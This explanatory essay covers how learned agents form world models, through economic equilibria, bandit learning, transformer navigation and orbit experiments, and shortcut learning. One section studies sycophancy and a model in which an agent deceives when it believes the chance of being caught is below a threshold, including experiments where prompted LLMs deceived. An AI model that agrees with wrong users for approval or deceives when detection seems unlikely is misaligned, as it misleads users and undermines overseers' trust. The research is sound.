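Even an agent that can reach every goal in its environment may be wrong about causes. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Suppose an agent runs a boiler and believes the gauge controls the pressure. If none of its actions can move the gauge without changing the pressure, this mistake will never stop it from reaching a goal. But if a technician sets the gauge by hand, the agent will wrongly expect the pressure to change. An agent therefore needs more knowledge to cope with changes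 to its environment than to reach new goals within it, and good results on a wide range of tasks don't show that it has that knowledge.

### Information and use

Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system that stores its answers shows the difference most clearly. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 either-or choices for each transition, a table of about 100,000 stored answers, plus a list of routes between states, would be enough to pass all the tests in the proof. A researcher could calculate every transition probability from that table, but no part of the table would predict the next state.

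Such a table is much less plausible when the goals are open-ended. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, meaning the exponent also grows exponentially. No system could store a separate answer for each goal, so one that succeeds at arbitrary new goals must calculate its answers. Predicting the consequences of actions is an obvious way to do this, but the theorems don't show that it is the only way.

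Richens and colleagues also describe how to recover an agent's own model rather than the true probabilities. The researcher assumes that the agent has a model and chooses nearly optimally according to it, even if those choices work badly in reality. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, within the same error bound. This could reveal false beliefs as well as true ones, but only if the system satisfies that assumption.

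## How a false model can survive training

An agent learns from the results of its actions, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last indefinitely, even if the agent keeps learning.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives an average reward of 0.6 and option B gives 0.1, but the agent believes B gives 0.5. It rightly chooses A every time. The rewards it receives confirm its belief about A and carry no information about B, so after a million rounds it still believes B gives 0.5. Then A's average falls to 0.4. Once the agent finds this out, it switches to B and gets 0.1. It will soon switch back if it can still learn about B, but if its belief about B became fixed when training ended, it will keep choosing B, with a regret of 0.3 per round.

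The false belief was harmless before the change only because A really was better. If B had given a reward of 0.9 all along, the agent would still have chosen A and received 0.3 less per round, without ever finding out.

### Beliefs that nothing tests

Economists call this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium. As Levine and Fudenberg defined it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they all play this way. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a government that wrongly believes low inflation causes high unemployment. It keeps inflation high to protect jobs, so it never sees what low inflation would do.

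Experimenting can expose a false belief, but learners may gain too little from an experiment to try it. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) compares two superstitions that could each deter crime. One is that lightning strikes criminals. Patient young people would try a few crimes, survive and stop believing it. The other comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which the accused leapt into a river. If they drowned, the accuser took their house, and if they survived, the accuser was put to death. Anyone who believes that the innocent never drown will be afraid to make a false accusation. When crime is rare, people seldom have the chance to accuse anyone, so they would gain little from finding out whether lying is safe. Even patient, rational learners can therefore keep believing in the river's judgment.

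A greedy algorithm never experiments and always chooses the option that looks best on the data so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved that it can get stuck on an inferior option forever if and only if a "decoy" exists. A decoy is a model that the learner considers possible, that is right about the inferior option's reward, and that makes this option look best. If the true rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, a model with 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B is a decoy. But if the learner knows that the two rewards add up to 1.5, it can work out from A's reward that B is better, and no decoy is possible.

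Even a learner that considers every possibility can get stuck. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and updates those probabilities perfectly. Leike and Hutter gave it a strong initial belief that any departure from a certain routine would bring zero reward for ever. While the agent follows the routine, this belief predicts exactly the same observations as its other hypotheses do on average, so no evidence counts against it. An agent that starts about 99 per cent sure will stay that sure. It will keep to the routine, whether good or bad, unless the routine's expected reward falls to about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can ease the problem.

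Language models face this problem mainly in reinforcement learning, where they get scores only for answers they produce. When they learn to predict existing text, their predictions don't affect which text they see next, although several world models may still fit that text equally well.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a language model's average score while making it greedier and more likely to get stuck on a worse option. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Over 300 rounds, the trained models had less regret than the original model, but they more often permanently stopped choosing the best option. In any one run, they tended to choose it either almost always or very rarely. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 models of three sizes and also lists greediness as a common failure in similar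 tasks.

### When every available model is wrong

Exploration helps only if the agent can represent what it finds. A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that are all false, so the agent can at most settle on the one that best fits its data.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and her comments have no effect. But she assumes that each student will perform as before, plus or minus the effect of her comment. If she praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below, the students she criticised will do about 0.8 standard deviations better the second time, on average, and those she praised will do about 0.8 worse. She concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it. Although she regularly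 tries both, seeing more students only makes her more certain. If she had considered that performances might move back towards the average on their own, the same data would have corrected her.

Esponda and Pouzo call a stable outcome of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It has two conditions: the agent's behaviour is the best available according to its belief, and that belief is the best fit to the data that its behaviour produces. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given action, this is

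*D* = sum over outcomes *y* of *q*(*y*) · ln [ *q*(*y*) / *m*(*y*) ]

where *q*(*y*) is the true probability of the outcome and *m*(*y*) is the probability in the agent's model. *D* is zero if the model is exactly right about that action. Esponda and Pouzo average it over the agent's actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, so errors about actions it never takes don't count. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out, self-confirming beliefs must match what the agent observes, whereas Berk-Nash beliefs need only fit as well as possible, even if the fit is poor.

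A misspecified model can still lead to the best possible behaviour. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a taxpayer who doesn't realise that tax rates rise with income. Suppose the tax on an income of *z* thousand pounds is *z*²/200 thousand, and the taxpayer dislikes the effort of earning that income as much as paying the tax. The best income is then £50,000, at which the average tax rate is 25 per cent and the rate on the next pound is 50 per cent. One taxpayer fits a straight line to her tax bills. She wrongly believes that the rate on an extra pound is the same at every income, but the slope of her line matches the true rate at her own income, so she earns £50,000. Another assumes that the rate on the next pound equals his average rate, so he works too hard and earns about £67,000.

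The first taxpayer behaves correctly, but her model fails if her situation changes much. If someone offers her a job paying £100,000, she will expect to pay £37,500 in tax, when the true figure is £50,000.

### A chatbot that learns to agree

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. They call an agent's set of models misspecified if, for at least one action, even the closest model in the set has a nonzero KL divergence from the truth. The agent's actions determine what data it gets, the data determine which of its models fits best, and that model determines which action looks best. A behaviour is stable if this loop leads back to it.

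In their example, a user says something false, and the agent can either agree or correct the user. Agreeing wins approval with probability *p*S and correcting wins approval with probability *p*H. The agent wants approval, but it considers only models in which agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting does so with probability 1 − θ. It cannot represent a user who usually approves of both. If *s* is the share of answers in which it agrees, the best-fitting value is

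θ = *s* · *p*S + (1 − *s*) · (1 − *p*H)

The agent agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects the user if it is below.

Suppose agreeing wins approval 60 per cent of the time and correcting wins it 80 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, infers that corrections would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects estimates θ at 0.2 and goes on correcting. Occasional experiments don't fix the error. If the agent corrects one user in five, it sees that these corrections usually win approval, but its estimate of θ is still 0.52, so agreeing still looks better. It has to correct more than a quarter of users before correcting looks better.

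The table shows one example of each of the four main cases.

| Approval for agreeing / correcting | θ after always agreeing | θ after always correcting | What the agent settles on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Agreeing | Agreeing |
| 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Correcting | Correcting |
| 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Either, depending on its history | Correcting |
| 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Neither: it keeps switching | Correcting |

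"Best" here means most likely to win approval. An agent with an accurate model would correct users whenever *p*H is greater than *p*S, which is true of half of all possible pairs of approval rates. Xu and colleagues prove that their agent is certain to end up doing so only if *p*H is above 0.5 and *p*S is below 0.5, which is true of a quarter of the pairs. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with a fluent false answer in place of agreement and a true answer in place of correction.

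In this example, an agent can also be honest while holding a false belief. The agent in the second row always corrects users and believes that agreeing would win approval 10 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. If approval for corrections then falls from 90 to 45 per cent, correcting is still the better choice. But the agent now infers that agreeing would win approval 55 per cent of the time, and it starts to switch back and forth between correcting and agreeing.

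All of this depends on the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. An agent that estimated them separately and tried both answers often enough would learn to correct users in the last three rows. Xu and colleagues assume the restriction and do not derive it from how language models learn. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes that most papers in this field also take the misspecification as given.

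Sycophancy also doesn't require a misspecified model. In the first row, an agent with an accurate model would agree too, because agreeing wins more approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains sycophancy this way, tracing it to biases in the human preferences that developers use for training, and proposes a correction to the reward. The two explanations differ only where honesty already earns more reward and the agent still fails to learn it.

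### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They didn't train any of the models. They prompted each one to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", then had it choose 50 times between agreeing with a false statement and correcting it. Before each choice, they showed it its last ten choices and their scores. They repeated this ten times for each point on a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates.

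The results broadly matched the theory. By the end, the models almost never agreed when only corrections usually won approval, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. When both usually won approval, the outcome varied widely between runs. The models switched most often when both usually failed.

But these patterns have simpler explanations. A model that repeats whatever just worked and changes whatever just failed will also switch most when both answers usually fail. And after ten agreeing answers in a row, the visible history contains no corrections, so a greedy model could keep agreeing even if it estimated the two approval rates separately. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an agent that already knows both rates, not with one that has an adequate set of models but explores too little.

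A different history could distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model sees that it won approval six of the eight times it agreed with the user and both times it corrected the user. The agent in the theory would calculate θ as 0.6 and agree. A greedy agent that estimates each action's approval rate separately would get 75 per cent for agreeing and 100 per cent for correcting, so it would correct the user.

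### Do prior beliefs matter more than rewards?

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than on the size of rewards. Their main support is a second model, in which an agent chooses between honesty, which always pays 10, and deception, which pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception is worthwhile only if the agent believes the chance of getting caught is below

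(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

An agent that can only believe the risk of being caught is below 0.45 will always deceive, however often it gets caught, while one that can only believe the risk is above 0.45 will always be honest, even if nobody is checking. An agent that can believe either may stay honest because it thinks the risk is high, but as long as it is honest it never finds out whether it is right. If the true risk is above 0.45, trying deception would teach it to stop, though a single deception could do serious harm.

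The payoffs still matter because they set the threshold. An agent that can't believe the risk is above 10 per cent will still be honest if the penalty is greater than 800, and one that can't believe the risk is below 90 per cent will still deceive if the prize is greater than 1,000. In the sycophancy model, the agent's possible beliefs are the same in every row of the table, so the differences between rows come only from the approval rates. The sudden changes in behaviour don't depend on false beliefs either, since an agent with perfect knowledge also switches abruptly when the better option changes.

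The second experiment can't answer the question. Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and varied the true risk of getting caught from 0 to 100 per cent, using three prompts. The first described a hacker who puts the risk below 10 per cent and rarely updates this estimate, "even after failures", and the second a cautious security researcher who puts it above 90 per cent and whose highest priority is safety. All six models deceived nearly every time with the first prompt, even when they were almost certain to get caught, and almost never with the second, even when the risk was zero. The third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent, and deception became less common as the true risk rose.

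This is good evidence that the models followed the prompts, but weak evidence about beliefs that form in training. The reason is that the prompts supplied the beliefs, and in two cases also a role to play, while the models' weights never changed.

Xu and colleagues nonetheless recommend building agents that cannot form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions, for example by adding a component whose risk estimates never fall below some minimum. When the true risk is lower than that minimum, the agent would be safe because its world model is wrong. A designer would have to set the minimum high enough that even the largest possible prize would not justify the unsafe action. A real agent also has far more than two actions, many with risks that nobody has listed.

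## Good routes and good orbit predictions from wrong models

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, prompts supplied the false beliefs. Networks can also form a wrong world model in training, and two experiments show this in settings simple enough for researchers to know the true model exactly. In one, networks learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan, and in the other, a network learned to predict the orbits of planets. All of them did their tasks almost perfectly. But later work found that one of the taxi networks had a much better map than its mistakes suggested, and that small changes to the orbit experiment led a network to learn Newton's forces.

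### Why legal moves prove little

Checking that a network suggests only turns that exist can establish little about its map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of the game Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full. A move is legal if the column has room. A program could pick a column at random each time and keep no record of the game. If each column holds 1,000 discs, all seven have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the possible positions. The program's moves are therefore nearly always legal, although it contains no information about the board.

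Telling two positions apart requires looking further ahead. If a column has room for three more discs in one position and four in another, dropping four discs there is legal only in the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal in one but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether it allows the right continuations after each of two sequences that lead to different states. A network has to pass both. The random Connect 4 program treats every position alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly and fails the distinction test.

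### Directions for Manhattan

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014 and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn in these lists, without giving them a map.

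There were three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest route for each ride (2.9 million routes). The second contained the routes that would be shortest with various random delays on the streets, as in traffic (31 million). The third contained random walks that could start anywhere (91 million).

On new pairs of origins and destinations, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid. The shortest-path network produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time. Each network's top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time.

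For the compression test, the researchers picked an intersection, a destination and two different routes of equal length to that intersection. They had the network generate 30 complete continuations after one route, then checked the probability it gave each turn in them after the other route. The network failed if any turn had a probability of 1 per cent or less. The shortest-path network scored 0.10, the network with simulated traffic 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50. As in Connect 4, the random-walk network's failures appeared only when the researchers looked further ahead. It scored 1.00 when they compared only the next turn.

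The compression scores depend on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as allowed. With a threshold of one in a million, the three scores rise to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.99. But the networks then allow so many turns that they distinguish poorly between states. The random-walk network identifies only 11 per cent of the continuations that separate two different states, compared with all of them at the original threshold.

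The distinction test is a somewhat unfair measure of the shortest-path network, which picked out 20 per cent of those continuations, because even a perfect route planner would do badly on it. Such a planner would reject most legal continuations as too long. The compression test doesn't have this problem, because a perfect planner would suggest the same route from an intersection to a destination however the taxi had reached that intersection.

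### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They had the network produce routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each route. They drew the real street wherever a turn was legal and otherwise added a new street in the stated direction, joining it to whichever nearby intersection allowed the greatest number of the following turns. In the version they show for the random-walk network, new streets were limited to half a mile and intersections to four exits. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The procedure still failed on 1,987 of the routes.

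A network with a perfect map might still write down a few wrong turns. To allow for this, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, and they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

A driver needs a good map most when forced off the planned route. In the detour experiment, the researchers overrode each of the network's turns with a fixed probability. The replacement was a random legal turn or, in an adversarial version, the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid, with random detours before the slash and adversarial ones after it.

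| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 / 66 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 96 | 52 / 64 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 74 / 51 |

The shortest routes in the data have about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about two-thirds of these routes will have no detours. The shortest-path network completed close to that share, so it apparently failed on most routes with even one detour.

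The random-walk network was far more robust, and still produced valid routes more than nine times out of ten when the researchers overrode half its turns. Detours caused only the two networks that learned from shortest routes to fail, although MIT's article on the work states that all the navigation models did. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so they contain no examples of recovering from one, whereas random walks often lead away from the destination and back. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello between a network trained on random games and one trained on championship games.

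They also tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further clues the same way after both sets only 21 per cent of the time. The highest score was 53 per cent, from a version of Qwen 1.5. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old.

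### A wrong map or a lost place

A driver with a perfect map will still try to take impossible turns if they are wrong about where they are. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found that its main problem was keeping track of its location.

The researchers averaged the network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a typical pattern for it. By comparing the activity during a new ride with these patterns, they could tell where the taxi was. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they were right at least 90 per cent of the time. They could also tell from the activity which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89 per cent accuracy at intersections they had not used to fit their method.

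The network uses this information to choose its turns. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. When they inserted the pattern for a random intersection, this happened only 8 per cent of the time. By the standard of Li and colleagues, the network therefore has a causal world model.

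The network loses its place because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It packs more than 4,500 of these patterns into a small part of its internal space, so many of them are similar. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at its real position. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns. The network can then recover its place from its record of recent positions.

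The signal is weakest late in a long ride, when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such moments make up only 0.1 per cent of those in training, but 5.4 per cent of those in rides between random pairs of points like the ones Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. They account for 57 per cent of the rides that leave the road. Detours have the same effect. A single forced turn does little damage, but a series of them keeps the taxi far from its destination for a long time.

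This weakens the original case against the random-walk network's map. Changing turns at random doesn't reproduce the errors of a network that confuses particular intersections, so the comparison with randomly altered routes can't rule out a good map. The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from that test, and the network had the right position after both routes in every pair. The 94 pairs that failed did so later, during the continuations.

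As a final check, the researchers strengthened the pattern for the true position throughout each ride. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. With adversarial detours on 75 per cent of turns, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the failures, but many remained after this fairly crude repair.

Better training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the network on the random walks six times instead of once, because it was still improving after the first pass. With random detours on 75 per cent of turns, 85 per cent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 per cent in the original experiment, although the two tests used different pairs of intersections. The figure rose to 95 per cent when they also trained the network to predict its next internal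 state from its current state and the next turn. This amounts to training it directly on a rule for change, the second half of the definition of a world model.

Results are less consistent for training a network to predict several turns at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that this improves compression on the Manhattan routes. In Teoh and colleagues' experiment, it helped with detours but left compression almost unchanged, at 0.64 instead of 0.65.

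Even so, the shortest-path network appears to lack an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and could tell where a turn would lead only 23.5 per cent of the time. They did find a pattern that represents the direction of the destination, and they could steer the taxi by changing it. The scores would also be low if the network stored a map in a form that their methods can't read, but such a map should have helped with detours, and the network completed no routes in their version of the adversarial test.

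The routes used in training mattered much more than its smaller size. Using a random-walk network with roughly the same number of weights, the researchers could reliably identify the position at 99.7 per cent of intersections. A company that judged the original networks by how short their routes were would have picked the one with by far the worse map.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position.

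The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. An R² this high is easier to reach than it sounds, because planets move little between observations. By the researchers' error figures, a rule that each planet stays where it is would score at least 0.998. The network still did far better than this rule, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

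The researchers gave the network new tasks to find out what these predictions were based on. Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises from a few examples. Despite the name, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

The method is easiest to follow in one of their simpler cases, a marker that moves left and right along a line of five positions. It has four steps:

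1. Train a network to predict the marker's next move.
2. Label each position 0 or 1 at random, then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 examples, each a sequence of moves with the label of the position it leads to.
3. Have the network label new sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat the last two steps with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network tracks the position, it should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, and often give different labels to two that lead to different positions. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for telling positions apart. Yet its top prediction for the next move was always legal. It was more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves, such as the three in the middle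 of the line, much as the taxi network had similar patterns for intersections with the same exits.

An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks, each based on a different simple function of this state. They compared it with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

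They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path, so a network could fail at this task because it has almost no information about the planet's mass. The researchers therefore included the true force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within a system, only the distance varied. Finally, they took five samples of 1,000 predictions each and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. In the results below, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

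| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the oracle made the predictions, the search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search and the data didn't cause the wrong formulas.

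All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search of this kind will return odd formulas whenever the points follow no simple rule. The different formulas therefore don't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues write only that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. They suggest that it relies on many rules of thumb that each work in a limited range of cases.

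They also checked whether the unequal masses in a solar system caused the error, since a planet hardly moves its star. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The search then gave a force proportional to *m*₁ / exp(*r*), which weakens with distance but is still wrong. In a small test, three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions, though the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

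### How a shorter memory led to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the experimental set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, instead of giving the network positions as ordinary numbers. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which is random at the start of training. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

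The network learned the positions of the bins only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's position from its embedding, they got an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Gravity depends on distance, which a network with such a poor spatial map can hardly calculate. The network might have stored a better map in a form that this method misses, but Liu and colleagues show that the same method can recover a good map when there are fewer bins or more data.

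In small experiments with a point that swings back and forth, they found that the error in the map followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Here *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Under this rule, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In larger experiments, extra data helped less and less, and using fewer bins helped most.

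Using ordinary numbers for the coordinates avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues explain that to predict far ahead, a network has to use its own earlier predictions as input. With ordinary numbers, small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off into space. Bins limit this buildup because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Adding random noise to the past positions during training also limits it, because the network learns to correct for errors in its input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data tested.

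Even then, the network had only a rough representation of force. As a last change, Liu and colleagues restricted the network to a planet's two most recent positions. Under Newton's laws, these are enough to work out the next position, because together they give the planet's velocity. The researchers then used probes, small predictors trained to read a fact off a network's internal activity, and these predicted the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999.

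A network that could use 100 past positions appears instead to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, which is Kepler's model rather than Newton's. Probes could read the size, shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse from the network with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for force was only about 0.9.

These results show that a transformer trained to predict orbits doesn't have to end up with a jumble of rules. But the network with the smallest error had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's laws, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have missed the one that represented forces well. The more accurate network predicted better because it had a longer memory, and a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

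Kepler's model is correct in this setting, since a single planet around a fixed star follows an ellipse. In Andreas's ranking, it is closer to the orrery than to the simulator. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and a network that could only continue ellipses would mispredict its path.

Liu and colleagues also worked with a simpler problem than the original, with a single planet, a fixed time between observations and the same strength of gravity in every system. Their probes show that the short-memory network represents forces, but they don't show that it would apply them to a new task, which the inductive bias probe tests. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Researchers studying a system with unknown laws couldn't choose that way, and choosing by prediction error would have led them towards a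 longer memory in this experiment.

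## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A person can have a correct belief without having knowledge, and philosophers have long asked what such a person lacks. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to the city of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Travellers will arrive whichever guide they follow, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. But he adds that people tend to lose true opinions unless they work out the reasons for them.

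A neural network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so the network may keep recommending a road after it has closed.

Good reasons don't always turn a true opinion into knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man called Smith who has applied for a job. The company's president has told him that another applicant, Jones, will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he had good evidence for it, but he drew it from the false belief that Jones would get the job, and it is true only by luck.

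The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) discusses two conditions that a lucky belief may fail to meet. A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false, and safe when it is true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. Smith's belief is neither, because he would have believed the same thing with nine coins in his pocket. Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, and it is hard to say which situations are similar enough to count for safety. Both ideas still suggest useful tests for AI. A researcher can change the fact that determines the right answer and check whether the system's answer changes with it. The researcher can also keep the task the same and check whether the answers stay right in different circumstances.

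### Word overlap

A shortcut is a cue that gives right answers in training but isn't what makes them right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports a clear example in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A network could get this right by using the grammar, or by answering yes whenever every word of the first sentence also appears in the second.

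The standard training set for this task has 392,702 pairs of sentences. All the words overlap in 2,419 of them, and the answer is yes for 2,158 of these and no for 261. A network that took the shortcut of always answering yes when all the words overlap would be right on 89 per cent of these pairs, and the shortcut would cause errors on only about one in 1,500 pairs in the whole set.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test in which half the sentence pairs have overlapping words but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. They tried four networks, including BERT, then one of the best language models, which scored 84 per cent on the standard test. On the misleading pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the networks mostly scored below 10 per cent. BERT got none right when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other research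 had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed but didn't use it for this task.

The researchers then added 30,000 examples like those in the new test to the training data. After this, BERT did very well on the new test, but its score on the standard test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent, too little to show how much the model had improved.

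Counterexamples can also teach a network a new shortcut. In another version, the added examples included passive sentences where the answer was no, but none where it was yes. BERT then failed on every passive sentence where the answer was yes, probably because it had learned to answer no to all passive sentences.

Models newer than BERT have the same problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of the standard data got 39 and 45 per cent of the misleading pairs right. A method designed to discourage such shortcuts raised the scores to 48 and 50 per cent. These are not the strongest current models, and the small training set gave them few counterexamples to learn from.

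### The hospital in the X-ray

Shortcuts can be much harder for people to see than overlapping words. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

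The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

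Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which of two hospitals an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But the marker wasn't necessary, because on average about three-quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

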